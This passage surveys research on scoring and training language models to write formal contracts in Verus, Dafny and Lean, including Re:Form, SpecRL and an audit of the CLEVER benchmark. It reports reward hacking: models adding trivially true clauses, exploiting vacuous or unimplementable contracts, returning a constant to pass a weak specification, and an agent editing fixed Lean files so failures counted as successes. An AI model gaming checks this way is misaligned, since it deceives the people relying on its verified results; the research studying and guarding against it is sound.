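They made such contracts from 395 accepted programs whose contracts were equivalent to the reference and passed every test. In each, they changed either the precondition or the postcondition, by adding or deleting a clause or by changing a comparison, such as n ≥ 0 to n > 0. They kept a changed contract only if Verus still accepted the program and proved the new condition strictly stronger or weaker than the old one. This left 943 variants.

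| Change | Variants | Caught by the tests | Test cases designed to show the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | 394 | 391 | valid inputs with right outputs |
| Weaker precondition | 62 | 46 | invalid inputs |
| Weaker postcondition | 415 | 334 | wrong outputs |
| Stronger postcondition | 72 | 0 | right outputs |

The tests caught 81.8% of the variants overall, but none of the 72 with stronger postconditions. They missed these because Wang and colleagues obtained the right outputs by running the reference program. A variant with a stronger postcondition stays in the experiment only if Verus proves that the variant's own, unchanged code meets that postcondition. Wang and colleagues state as an assumption that this code returns the same outputs as the reference program on the test inputs. If it does, every right output also meets the stronger postcondition. The stronger postcondition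 also rejects the wrong outputs, so they don't expose the variant either.

Tests built from a single reference program's outputs can miss a contract that is too strict. Suppose an array search may return any position where t occurs, and the reference program scans from the left. For [7, 3, 7] and t = 7, the test suite contains the output 0. A contract that requires the first position passes this test but wrongly rejects 2, which the reference program never returns. To catch this fault, the test suite needs correct outputs from other programs or outputs constructed from the reference contract.

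Other methods that test contracts by running code share this weakness. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) evaluates postconditions for 420 Python and Java methods from open-source projects by running each method's original code and, on average, more than 20 deliberately broken versions of it. A postcondition passes if the original code never violates it and every broken version does. This is a demanding test of whether a postcondition is strong enough, and GPT-5 passed it in at most 17% of attempts in Python and 43% in Java. But a postcondition that requires some incidental choice made by the original code can also pass.

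If each input has only one right answer, a postcondition that is too strict for an input must reject that answer, and a test with that input will catch it. *AuXSpec* takes only problems of this kind from programming contests for its training data, because a single reference output can't represent several right answers.

The tests missed 95 other variants because they lacked a suitable case. In one task, the researchers deleted the condition N > 0 from a precondition that also required the array to have length N. The weakened precondition admitted an empty array with N = 0. Every invalid input in the suite also had the wrong length, so the remaining condition still rejected it. Wang and colleagues recommend that each invalid input violate a different condition and each wrong output violate a different guarantee.

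These detection rates apply to small artificial edits. Mistakes that models make on their own may be easier or harder to catch.

### Which contract is at fault

Even a real counterexample shows only that two contracts disagree. In *AuXSpec*, proof agents compared the stated and runnable versions of the postcondition in samples from 13 models and found six counterexamples. The fault was in the stated version three times, in the runnable version twice and in the condition for valid inputs once.

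Reference specifications can contain errors that people overlook. In one of the *AuXSpec* reference problems, a missing pair of parentheses changed the meaning of a postcondition so that it rejected every output. An expert reviewer had approved it, and the error was discovered only when an attempt to prove the two versions equivalent failed.

The direction of a failure suggests which contract to inspect first. In Wang and colleagues' study, Verus rejected at least one of L1 to L4 for 3,765 of the accepted programs.

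| Implications that Verus rejected | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the soundness direction | 599 | 15.9% |
| Only in the completeness direction | 1,599 | 42.5% |
| Both postcondition checks, with equivalent preconditions | 521 | 13.8% |
| Both precondition checks, with equivalent postconditions | 50 | 1.3% |
| Other combinations | 996 | 26.5% |

For the 599 programs that failed only in the soundness direction, Verus proved that the generated contract is no stronger than the reference. The fault is probably in the generated contract, which may leave something out. Test cases can confirm this and show what to change. For example, one function should return a shortest list from a collection, but its generated contract requires only that the result have the right length. Given a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract accepts [9]. Requiring the result to be one of the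 lists in the collection fixes this.

For the 1,599 programs that failed only in the completeness direction, the reference may be at fault instead. Their code provably meets any extra guarantee in the contract, so running it can't produce a counterexample, and the reference may lack that guarantee only because someone forgot to include it.

However, the pattern doesn't prove that the reference is weak. The reference's author may have left the choice open on purpose. The two contracts may also be equivalent. In that case, Verus may have failed to find the proof, or the postconditions may differ only on inputs that neither contract admits. Such differences matter here because Wang and colleagues compare the postconditions without a guard.

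To decide which references to review, the researchers looked for extra requirements that several models had written independently. They selected a task if it had at least six accepted programs and at least 80% of them, from three or more models, had a postcondition that provably implied the reference postcondition, but Verus couldn't prove the converse. They applied the same rule to preconditions. Agreement between models is useful evidence, but it can also come from a shared habit. For example, several models might require array search to return the first matching position because most search code scans from the left.

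They also looked for vacuous references, both by checking them directly and by inference. If a generated postcondition is always true and implies the reference postcondition, the reference postcondition is always true too. The vacuity check had flagged some generated contracts that were equivalent to their references, and in 17 of these cases the same proof showed that the reference was also vacuous.

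These searches selected 61 of the 762 references. Two judges independently compared each one with the behaviour of its reference program and agreed on 57, and an expert then reviewed every decision. They identified 36 candidate defects:

- 20 references left out a guarantee.
- 7 stated a condition incorrectly, such as a range of values.
- 6 were vacuous.
- 3 left out a property that a Verus contract can't express.

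The researchers reviewed only the 61 references that looked suspicious, not the other 701, so finding defects in 36 of them doesn't mean that 59% of the benchmark's references are defective. They call the defects "candidates" because they compared the references with programs and not with the original task descriptions. A reference's writer may have deliberately left out some of what the program does.

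One of the defective references was the `min_array` contract described earlier. Repairing it made 10 of the 11 generated contracts equivalent to it. The researchers present this repair as a case study, not as an estimate of how often such repairs work. When several models share a guarantee, they advise benchmark maintainers to adopt it only if the task requires it and the existing program still verifies. The maintainers should then recheck the test-case labels, because the old reference partly determined which outputs counted as wrong.

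## Rewarding one-way strength in training

If a useless contract passes a benchmark's checks, the score is a little too high. If the same contract is rewarded in training, the model learns to write more contracts like it. One way to judge a scoring rule is therefore to look for the contract that satisfies it while requiring the least knowledge of the task.

### The cheapest contract under each rule

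| What earns the reward | Cheapest contract that passes | What the contract promises |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier acceptance alone | `ensures true` | nothing about the output |
| Completeness direction alone | `requires false`, `ensures true` | nothing at all |
| Soundness direction alone | `requires true`, `ensures false` | something impossible |
| Acceptance and soundness | a restatement of the code | exactly what this program does |

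Under verifier acceptance alone, `ensures true` is the cheapest contract because its proof needs no loop invariants about the result.

In the completeness direction, `ensures true` alone doesn't earn the reward, because without a precondition, Pg ⇒ Pr fails whenever the reference excludes an input. Adding `requires false` makes the implication hold, and the contract would still earn the reward if verifier acceptance were also required.

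The soundness direction has the opposite shortcut, a contract that accepts every input and allows no output. A model could write `requires true` and `ensures false` for all tasks without reading any of them, but this works only if nothing checks the contract against code.

Requiring both acceptance and soundness rules out all of these contracts, unless the reference is vacuous. But the model can still write a contract that describes the code instead of the task. Suppose a deterministic program returns f(x) on input x, Pg admits the inputs on which the program runs safely, and Qg is y = f(x). The program meets this contract. If it also meets the reference, f(x) satisfies Qr for every x that Pr admits, so Pr ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr holds. Pr ⇒ Pg holds too, because the program runs safely on all those inputs.

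In Dafny, the model can write the algorithm a second time as a function and state in the postcondition that the method returns the function's value. This doesn't require understanding what the program is for, but Dafny still needs loop invariants that connect the code to the function, and the comparison with the reference specification still needs a proof.

If the model writes both the code and the contract, the combined rule guarantees that the code meets the reference. If the code already exists, the model writes only the contract, and the reward should be judged by how well the resulting contract describes the code.

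### A reward for matching or exceeding the reference

*Re:Form* trains Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on existing code. The model receives a Dafny program without its annotations and returns the whole program with a contract and loop invariants added.

The researchers built a dataset of about 20,000 programs, most of which started as Python functions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated them into Dafny and wrote the reference contracts. In an earlier trial on 100 samples, it converted 55, against 45 for the next-best model. Whenever Dafny rejected a program, Claude received the error messages and tried again, up to ten times. The researchers kept the programs that verified. People spot-checked the results but wrote no contracts by hand.

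Verifier acceptance was therefore the main filter on the references. *Path2Spec* found that models tend to weaken or drop clauses that a verifier keeps rejecting, so some of these references are probably weak.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, on 3,000 programs. Reinforcement learning followed on another 4,500, with up to three rewards:

- The syntax reward requires the annotated program to compile.
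- The verification reward requires Dafny to prove that the code meets the generated contract.
- The subset reward requires the generated contract to be at least as strong as the reference.

The subset reward requires Dafny to prove Pr ⇒ Pg and Pr ⇒ (Qg ⇒ Qr), the two implications of the soundness direction. In the paper's example, the code starts with k and subtracts 1 n times. The reference requires n > 0 and k > n, and ensures only that the result is at least 0. The generated contract requires n ≥ 0 and k ≥ 0, and ensures that the result is k − n.

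Any n and k that satisfy the reference precondition also satisfy the generated one. When k > n, a result of k − n is positive, so it also satisfies the reference postcondition. For k = 5 and n = 2, the generated contract allows only 3, while the reference also allows 0 or 100. But a contract identical to the reference would have earned the same subset reward.

The table gives results on 512 held-out programs. "Strong" is the share of contracts at least as strong as the reference.

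| Training | 3B model: verified | 3B model: strong | 14B model: verified | 14B model: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.0% | 26.6% | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Syntax and verification rewards | 85.2% | 30.7% | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| All three rewards | 75.0% | 44.7% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

When the 3B model was trained with the verification reward but without the subset reward, its verification rate rose sharply while its share of strong contracts kept falling. Adding the subset reward stopped the fall. The scores in the table don't drop below the supervised model's, so the decline is easier to see among verified programs. Assuming every strong contract also verified, strong contracts made up 55% of the model's verified programs after supervised fine-tuning, 36% with the verification reward and 60% with all three rewards.

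The model had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and add clauses that were trivially true. One contract included `ensures -1.111 == -1.111` and `ensures "abc" == "abc"`. Another included the condition that every element of a list was a number "or true". A filter that searched only for the text `ensures true` would miss all of these, but they add nothing to the contract's strength, so they don't affect the result of the subset check.

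The improvement carried over to harder programs, although the scores were much lower. On 300 programs, each assembled from several functions, the 14B model trained with all three rewards verified 14.0% and wrote strong contracts for 7.7%, compared with 8.3% and 4.7% for the supervised model. The reinforcement-learning run also used two regularization terms that kept the model's outputs more varied.

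### Whether the strength reward requires a true contract

A contract can be stronger than the reference simply because it makes false claims about the code. The verification reward penalizes such a contract, but the researchers describe the subset reward without saying that the program must verify first. According to the appendix, they write the two implications as assertions, insert them into the original code and run Dafny. This compares the two contracts without checking that the code meets the generated one.

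Where the assertions are placed also matters. The implication Pr ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr should cover every possible output, but Dafny checks an assertion only for the values that its analysis allows the variables to have at that point in the code. Suppose a program without loops returns a correct result, and the model's only postcondition is `ensures true`. At the end of the code, Dafny may be able to prove Qr from the computed result alone, in which case the assertion passes even though the generated contract is vacuous.

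One of the paper's own examples shows why a separate comparison would be safer. The task is to find a princess, marked "p", in an n-by-n grid. The reference requires the grid to contain a princess and promises the position of one. The model trained with the subset reward wrote a contract with two guarantees:

- If both coordinates of the answer are −1, the grid contains no princess.
- If neither coordinate is −1, the answer is the position of a princess.

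The paper calls this contract strictly stronger than the reference, but the contract does not constrain answers with exactly one coordinate equal to −1. For a one-cell grid that contains the princess, it accepts (−1, 0), which the reference rules out. The implication Pr ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr is therefore false. An assertion inside the code could still pass if the code never returns such an answer.

As printed, the contract would also fail verification because it reads `grid[i][j]` without requiring each row to have n cells, so Dafny would report a possible out-of-range read. The comparison does not reveal this problem because it assumes the reference precondition, which fixes the row length. If this contract earned the subset reward, it did so without being verifiable.

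These details affect how to interpret a variant trained with only the syntax and subset rewards. If the subset reward didn't depend on verification, `requires true` with `ensures false` would have earned the full reward. Yet the variant's programs still verified more often than the supervised model's, and its share of strong contracts was close to the main model's. The researchers may have run the comparison only on verified programs, as the category "Verified with Superior Specification" in their overview chart suggests, or the model may not have learned this shortcut.

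The researchers call this variant their best at exploration. They count a postcondition as novel if it adds something to the combined postconditions from 128 attempts by the supervised model. In 128 attempts, the variant produced at least one novel postcondition for more than 17% of programs, against about 8% for the main model. Novel postconditions don't have to be verified, so some of the additional ones may be false.

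A 3B model trained with the subset reward rarely failed by writing trivial contracts. The researchers examined 115 of its failures and classified 60 as weak, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial. The "weak" group also includes cases in which the comparison itself couldn't be parsed.

It also includes a contract for weather data whose problem the paper misdescribes. The reference precondition requires every reading to be at least −273.15. The generated one requires only that humidity and pressure be at least 0, and the paper attributes the problem to the missing limits on the other readings. But dropping a limit from a precondition makes a contract stronger. The implication Pr ⇒ Pg fails because a humidity of −5 satisfies the reference precondition but not the generated one.

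### The case for extra strength, and its cost

Rewarding contracts that go beyond the reference is useful when a model wrote the references, because requiring an exact match would teach the new model to reproduce the old one's omissions. *Re:Form* gives the example of a method that multiplies each number in a list by k if an option is on and by 4.0 otherwise. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote a contract that guaranteed exactly this relation between input and output. Neither the reference nor any of the supervised model's 128 attempts included that guarantee, so the better contract would have earned no reward if full equivalence had been required.

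The researchers also point out that contracts can be ordered by strength, so a stronger verified contract could replace the original reference and set a higher standard for later training. They suggest this as a possible curriculum, but their experiments keep the references fixed.

The same example shows the risk. The code determines the number 4.0, but nothing in the code shows whether the task requires it or a programmer picked it arbitrarily. If the contract promises 4.0, callers' proofs may depend on an arbitrary choice. The subset reward can't distinguish a requirement missing from the reference from an incidental implementation detail, because both make the contract stronger than the reference.

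If code has a bug, a specification generated from it can describe the bug as intended behavior. The researchers tried their trained model on six small programs with bugs or hidden assumptions. One was supposed to compute the absolute value of x but always returned x. The model's specification required a result of at least 0, so Dafny rejected the program. Dafny rejected two of the other programs for similar reasons, so the model doesn't always restate the code.

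That rejection is useful for finding bugs, but as training feedback it would discourage the contract that exposed the bug. That contract would earn no verification reward, while `ensures y == x` would earn it. A correct reference would keep `ensures y == x` from earning the subset reward, but no other true description of the buggy code could earn it either.

Rewarding one-way strength also leaves weak contracts in place wherever the reference is weak. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a method called `findItem`, which reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference requires a matching item to exist if the method returns true. It sets no condition for returning false, so a program that always returns false meets it.

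A model trained with a strength reward like *Re:Form*'s added one guarantee, that the method returns true if the first item matches. This made the contract stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, although the contract still allowed the method to return false when the only match came later in the list. After that, improving the contract could not raise the strength reward.

### Rewarding the rejection of wrong outputs

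Huang and colleagues' system, SpecRL, removes the reference contract from the reward. It measures strength by how many wrong outputs a contract rejects, and it constructs those outputs from the code.

A language model proposes inputs for a method, and the system runs the code to record the real outputs. The language model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. For a method that returns the maximum of a list, or −1 if the list is empty, the tests might include:

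- 14 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], which is the sum instead of the maximum
- 100 for the same list
- 3 for the same list, which is an element but not the largest
- 99 for the empty list

Suppose a contract requires a non-empty list and guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every element. It rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. It also accepts 99 for the empty list, because its precondition excludes that input. If the contract drops the precondition and requires the result to be an element whenever the list is non-empty, its score rises from one rejection in four to three. The tests therefore penalize both weak postconditions and over-strong preconditions.

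After building a set of tests, the system asks a language model which wrong outputs the tests might still miss, and adds tests for them. The three datasets average between 10 and 13 tests per program. They include only methods that the system can isolate and contracts that it can execute, so they kept 4,663 of the 15,906 verified programs in the largest source dataset.

Half of the total reward depends on the share of wrong outputs the contract rejects, and a contract can earn this half only if Dafny has verified the program. The system gives zero reward to vacuous contracts and to any model response that contains an `assume` statement or changes the original code. The model returns the whole program, so without the last two rules it could make the program easier to verify.

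To compare this reward with a strength reward, Huang and colleagues trained models with each, starting from the supervised models that the *Re:Form* team released. The two rewards differ only in the last half. Under the strength reward, which is the baseline, a contract earns all of that half if Dafny proves it at least as strong as the reference, and none of it otherwise. The table shows the results for the 7B model on 232 programs not used in training.

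| Average over single attempts | Supervised model | Strength reward | Wrong-output reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program verified | 5.4% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 18.2% | 17.6% | 24.3% |
| Contract at least as strong as the reference | 2.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% |

A higher rejection rate is unsurprising, since SpecRL trains for it. The bottom row is better evidence, because SpecRL beat the baseline on the measure the baseline had trained for. But the absolute numbers are small. With eight attempts per program, SpecRL produced at least one strong contract for 21 programs, the baseline for 18 and the supervised model for 15.

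Graded feedback probably explains part of the difference. The training method compares eight attempts at the same program, and if none of them beats the reference, they all get the same strength reward. The share of wrong outputs that a contract rejects can still distinguish a slightly better contract from a worse one. On `findItem`, the baseline's contract rejected five of eight wrong outputs, so SpecRL could still have rewarded an improvement. SpecRL's contract specified that the method returns true exactly when a match exists, and it rejected all eight.

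Huang and colleagues suggest another reason for the higher verification rate: a stronger contract for one function can make its callers easier to prove.

They also trained a 1.5B model without the verification requirement. It rejected 29.4% of wrong outputs, against 22.2% with the full reward, but its verification rate fell below the supervised model's 1.7%. Dropping the requirement is close to rewarding the soundness direction alone. A compilable contract with `ensures false` would reject every wrong output, along with every right one, and an unverified contract can gain reward from any false claim that happens to exclude the test outputs. At 29.4%, the model was still far from exploiting this fully.

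The *Re:Form* variant, by contrast, continued to verify more often than its supervised starting point. The two experiments used different rewards and programs, but the difference in results makes it more likely that the subset check in *Re:Form* depended on verification in some way.

SpecRL encourages contracts to restate the code more than the strength reward does. If the code searches an array from the left, SpecRL may record index 2 as a wrong answer when searching for 7 in [7, 3, 7], even though it is valid. A contract that allows any occurrence then earns less reward than one that requires the first. A strength reward would give both contracts the same score if the reference allowed any occurrence.

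Huang and colleagues want to help callers prove as much as possible about existing code, so tying the reward to the code suits their goal. This reward is a poor way to train a model to write contracts for a task that leaves choices open, because the model would learn to remove those choices.

### When the given contract is weak

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the model receives a fixed contract and writes the code. It earns full reward if Dafny accepts the program and partial credit if the program only compiles. Because the contract is fixed, the model can't write a vacuous one, but some of the given contracts were already too weak.

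The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny versions of problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. By the end of training, the reward had reached 0.752 on training tasks but had fallen to 0.539 on held-out tasks.

Logged outputs showed how the model earned some of this reward. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only a non-negative result, and the model's entire program was `result := 0`. Dafny correctly accepted it. The program would also pass a soundness check that used this contract as the reference, because the check can't recover a requirement that the reference leaves out.

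In a task about the area of a farm, the postcondition used a helper function that computes the right answer, a × b − a − b + 1, from the farm's two dimensions. The model's program just called this function. The thesis counts both this case and the Cowbell case as specification hacking, but only the Cowbell program is wrong. The fault in the farm case is that the task supplied the solution. Declaring the helper as a `ghost` function would block this shortcut, because Dafny doesn't let compiled code depend on the value of a ghost function.

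The analysis covers only five held-out tasks whose outputs the training system logged, so it doesn't show how much of the total reward came from such shortcuts. During training, the outputs for these tasks became short and nearly identical from one checkpoint to the next, which fits the same explanation.

For the next run, Claude Opus 4.5 rated how faithfully each contract matched its task, how much of the solution it revealed and how difficult the task was. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection, but only 196 of the 677 from APPS. On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The filter had also removed easy tasks, and the required output format had changed, so better contracts may not account for all of the drop in scores.

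## Requiring equivalence

A reward that checks implication in only one direction can go to a vacuous contract, which accepts every program, or to a contradictory one, which accepts none. Requiring both directions rules out the vacuous contract if the reference excludes at least one program, and the contradictory contract if the reference is implementable. It also rules out a contract that requires "the first position of t" when the reference allows "any position of t".

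The price is that the reference has to be right, because the model now has to reproduce it exactly, including any mistakes.

### Comparing contracts over all functions

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, built a benchmark on this requirement. It contains Lean versions of 161 HumanEval problems, each with a reference contract written by hand. Writing a contract took about 25 minutes on average, and a review by another annotator took 15 more. A system has to complete four steps:

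1. Write a contract from the English description, without seeing the reference.
2. Prove in Lean that this contract is equivalent to the reference.
3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference.

Step 4 uses the reference and not the model's own contract, so a mistake in step 1 doesn't affect the score for the program.

CLEVER states each contract as one condition on a function f and an input x. Call the reference R(f, x) and the generated contract G(f, x). A precondition goes inside the condition, as the left side of an implication. The theorem to prove in step 2 is then:

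for every f: (R(f, x) for all x) ⇔ (G(f, x) for all x)

In other words, a function meets the reference exactly when it meets the generated contract. The theorem compares the two sets of programs directly, without the four separate implications. It also avoids the earlier termination problem, because every Lean function in such a theorem returns a result on every input.

Problem 53, which asks for the sum of two integers, is the simplest example. The reference requires f(x, y) − x − y = 0, a deliberately roundabout wording that keeps models from copying the answer. A model wrote the contract f(x, y) = x + y. The proof has two parts:

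- Suppose f meets the reference. For any x and y, f(x, y) − x − y = 0, and adding x + y to both sides gives f(x, y) = x + y.
- Suppose f meets the generated contract. Then f(x, y) − x − y = (x + y) − x − y = 0.

This was the only problem that any system solved from start to finish in the original evaluation, which gave models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 ten minutes per problem. The best system at proving equivalence did so for 3 of the 161 problems, and the best system at steps 3 and 4 proved its program correct for 14.

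### When the theorem is too generous

Many contracts say something only about f(x), the output on the input in question. Such contracts can be written as R(x, y) and G(x, y), where y is the output, and compared pair by pair. If R(x, y) ⇔ G(x, y) for every x and y, CLEVER's theorem obviously holds. The converse holds too if the contracts are implementable:

1. Assume the theorem holds and some function f meets the reference. By the theorem, f also meets the generated contract.
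2. Suppose the contracts disagree on a pair (a, b), with R(a, b) true and G(a, b) false.
3. Let g be the function that returns b on input a and agrees with f everywhere else. Then g meets the reference on every input.
4. By the theorem, g also meets the generated contract on every input, so G(a, b) is true. This contradicts step 2.

If G accepts the pair and R rejects it, the same argument works with the two contracts swapped, because f meets both.

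The argument needs the function f from step 1, which doesn't exist if neither contract is implementable. Both sides of the theorem are then false for every f, so they are equivalent and the theorem holds. Any two unimplementable contracts for the same type of function therefore count as equivalent, however different they look. For example, array search without a precondition counts as equivalent to the contract `False` because one input, the array [3] with target 7, has no valid answer.

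Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found two such cases when they audited CLEVER. Problem 160 involves evaluating an arithmetic expression, but a helper function supplied with the problem returns no value when the expression divides by zero. The reference still requires a result, so no function can satisfy it. The reference for problem 67 lacks a precondition, and no output can satisfy it when the input is malformed. For both problems, Claude wrote a contract that was also unimplementable and proved it equivalent to the reference.

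A model could exploit this by writing `False` as its contract. The audit's summaries list 13 faulty references as unsatisfiable, at least on some input, and `False` would be equivalent to each of them. CLEVER's last step limits this exploit because no program can meet such a reference, so the system can't succeed on the whole problem. A reward for equivalence alone would lack this protection.

Sosso and colleagues suggest two repairs. One is to prove R(f, x) ⇔ G(f, x) separately for each input. The other is to prove that an actual program meets each contract.

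The input-by-input version would reject some good contracts, because CLEVER's references sometimes mention the function's output on other inputs. In one of Thakur and colleagues' prompt examples, the task is to return the absolute value of x, and the reference requires, among other things, that f(−x) = f(x). On input 3, a function with f(3) = 3 and f(−3) = −3 satisfies the contract "f(x) is the absolute value of x" but not the reference, so the input-by-input check fails. Over all inputs, however, both contracts accept only the absolute-value function.

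Requiring a program avoids this problem. Once a system has proved CLEVER's theorem, one program is enough, because any program that meets one contract also meets the other.

### An audit of 161 references

Sosso and colleagues ran three agent systems on every CLEVER problem: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The agents could run Lean, search its mathematical library and revise their work. Claude and GPT-5.4 had up to an hour per task, and Kimi, which ran more slowly, had up to four.

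If an agent couldn't prove equivalence, it had to explain why and support the explanation with an argument or a counterexample. It could report an error in the reference, an error in the generated contract, or a mismatch, meaning that the contracts differ but both are defensible readings of the description.

This gives two scores. A contract is "accepted" if Lean checks the equivalence proof. It is "valid" if the agent comparing the contracts judges it a defensible reading, whether or not it matches the reference. In the first run, the agents wrote contracts from the description alone. In the guided run they also had writing guidelines, example uses and test cases. The table gives the number of problems out of 161.

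| System | First run: valid | First run: accepted | Guided run: valid | Guided run: accepted | Either run: valid | Either run: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 | 59 | 157 | 56 | 158 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 136 | 49 | 140 | 56 | 150 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 121 | 34 | 123 | 42 | 140 | 46 |

Difficult proofs explain little of the gap. In the first run, Claude failed to prove 102 contracts equivalent, and only 4 of those attempts ran out of time. Claude attributed 66 of the other failures to the reference alone, 22 to a mismatch, 9 to its own contract and 1 to both contracts.

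The researchers combined Claude's runs and concluded that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. They sent the findings to CLEVER's authors, who reviewed and accepted all of them. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose reports the researchers hadn't used to reach these conclusions, also found the reference at fault in 77 of 81 cases (the 80 references and the faulty helper in problem 160).

The "valid" scores have weaker support because they depend on the agents' judgement of contracts that the same model wrote. The researchers inspected Claude's work, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the faults in the benchmark.

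Of the 80 faulty references, 48 express the intended idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake, found in 15 problems, is writing P ∧ Q instead of P → Q. When P is a precondition, the reference then requires P to hold for every input, so it is unimplementable if any input violates P. For example, the reference for problem 49 requires the modulus p to be positive instead of assuming it, so no output is acceptable when p = 0. In another 12 problems, missing parentheses change the meaning. Other references describe the wrong task. One specifies the smallest prime instead of the largest, and another specifies decrypting a message instead of encrypting it.

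In Problem 72, an attempt to prevent one kind of gaming caused a different fault. The function should return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o could copy this condition into its program, so they rewrote the reference as four implications. Under the first two, if the result is true, the list is a palindrome and the sum is at most w. The other two are the contrapositives, under which the result is false if either condition fails. Nothing requires the function to return true, so a program that always returns false meets the reference. A correct contract is stronger than this reference and therefore fails the equivalence test.

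### Different readings of the same description

Thirteen more problems have a sound reference that none of Claude's contracts matched, because the description allows other readings. In two of them, the function returns a list, and the reference accepts the list's elements in any order, while Claude's contracts require them to keep the order of the input.

The direction of the mismatches varied between systems. In the first run, Claude's contract was stronger than the reference in 15 cases, weaker in 1 and incomparable in 6. Kimi also tended to write stronger contracts (22 stronger, 7 weaker), while GPT-5.4 tended to write weaker ones (4 stronger, 12 weaker). The references often don't specify behaviour outside the intended inputs, which explains some of Claude's and Kimi's results, but GPT-5.4's results suggest that each model also has its own writing style.

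Guidance didn't bring Claude's contracts closer to the references. It cut the number of contracts in which Claude found a fault of its own from 10 to 2, but mismatches rose from 22 to 31 and the number of accepted contracts fell slightly. Claude was then asked to write every defensible reading it could find for the 105 problems without an equivalence proof from the guided run. It wrote 290 contracts, at most four per problem. Only 15 matched the reference, covering 11 problems, two of which were the ones with vacuous equivalences.

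Four problems are infeasible because of parts the system can't change. One is Problem 160, which has the faulty helper. Two others depend on conjectures that were unproved at the time of the audit: the Collatz conjecture and the claim that infinitely many Fibonacci numbers are prime.

The fourth, problem 32, asks for a root of a polynomial and requires the function to return a rational number, but a polynomial such as x³ + 2 has a real root and no rational one. The reference allows an approximate root. Neither the description nor the examples mention approximation, so all the generated contracts required an exact root. Problem 32 is also one of the 13 problems with more than one reading.

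### What the systems could do end to end

The original evaluation had 1 success in 161. Under the same criterion, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 56 problems, Kimi on 35 and Claude on 55 (59 with the extra contracts from the multiple-reading run). The newer systems had better models, better tools and more time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the improvement in the models.

The faulty references lower these numbers. When the agents wrote programs for their own contracts and proved them correct, Claude succeeded on 151 problems if the contract only had to be valid, but on 60 if it had to be equivalent to the reference. Lenient judgements of validity may explain some of the difference, but half of the references have confirmed errors, so it is hard to attribute most of it to Claude.

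A correctness proof often failed to reveal that a reference was wrong. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty references, since a program's author can see the reference and write code to satisfy it even if it misstates the task. Comparing contracts exposed many more of these errors, so equivalence checking is useful for finding mistakes in references even where it is unreliable as a score.

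Sosso and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks use random testing and review by an agent while people are still writing the references. They also want each description to have only one reading before scoring begins, perhaps by having a language model identify ambiguities for someone to resolve. Where an equivalence proof can't settle the matter, they suggest combining agents' judgements with tests and with programs proved against the generated contract. Those programs had exposed some faulty contracts that the equivalence check missed.

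### Gaming and errors that survive

Agarwal and colleagues define the goal as a contract that accepts exactly the behaviour the informal description intends. Equivalence to a reference is a substitute for that goal, and a model can match the reference without achieving the goal. In the audit, three generated contracts were provably equivalent to the reference because they repeated its error. One was Kimi's contract for problem 20, where the task is to find the two closest numbers in a list. The reference compares only distinct values, so it misses repeated numbers, whose distance is zero.

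More information can even lower the score. GPT-5.4's first contract for problem 95 repeated an error in how the reference classifies keys made of digits, and passed. In the guided run, the test cases exposed the error, and GPT-5.4 reported a fault in the reference instead of proving equivalence. If equivalence were the reward, training would favor the first contract. The same would happen with the weak contracts in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, where a model could get full reward for reproducing "the result is non-negative" and would get none for stating the actual task.

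Requiring equivalence also doesn't prevent a model from restating an algorithm. If the reference allows exactly one output for each admitted input, any correct algorithm computes that output. A contract that copies the reference precondition and requires the output to equal the algorithm's output is therefore equivalent to the reference. In the addition example, the generated contract f(x, y) = x + y is the whole program.

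A contract that restates the algorithm isn't a correctness problem if someone has proved it equivalent to the reference, but it is less useful to a person trying to check what the program is for. If tests replace the proof, an error in the algorithm can appear in both the code and the contract and go unnoticed. When the reference allows several outputs, as in array search, a contract that restates one algorithm fails the completeness check.

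A model can pass more easily if it has already seen the reference. CLEVER hides the reference while a system writes its contract, but the benchmark has been public since early 2025 and may have been in a model's training data. A memorized reference would pass immediately, even if it contained errors. Sosso and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain their main findings, because models that remembered the references would have matched them far more often. They also ran GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff precedes the benchmark's release, on 16 problems. It identified the reference as faulty in 7 of the 9 faulty cases and in none of the others. This supports their diagnosis of the references, but memorization could still have raised the number of accepted contracts.

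Some systems can also alter the problem they are asked to solve. In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the Lean file it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting a fixed specification. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. The researchers added a check that restored the original text and rejected new axioms. Any reward based on an equivalence proof needs this protection, because proving an altered theorem does not establish that the original contracts are equivalent.

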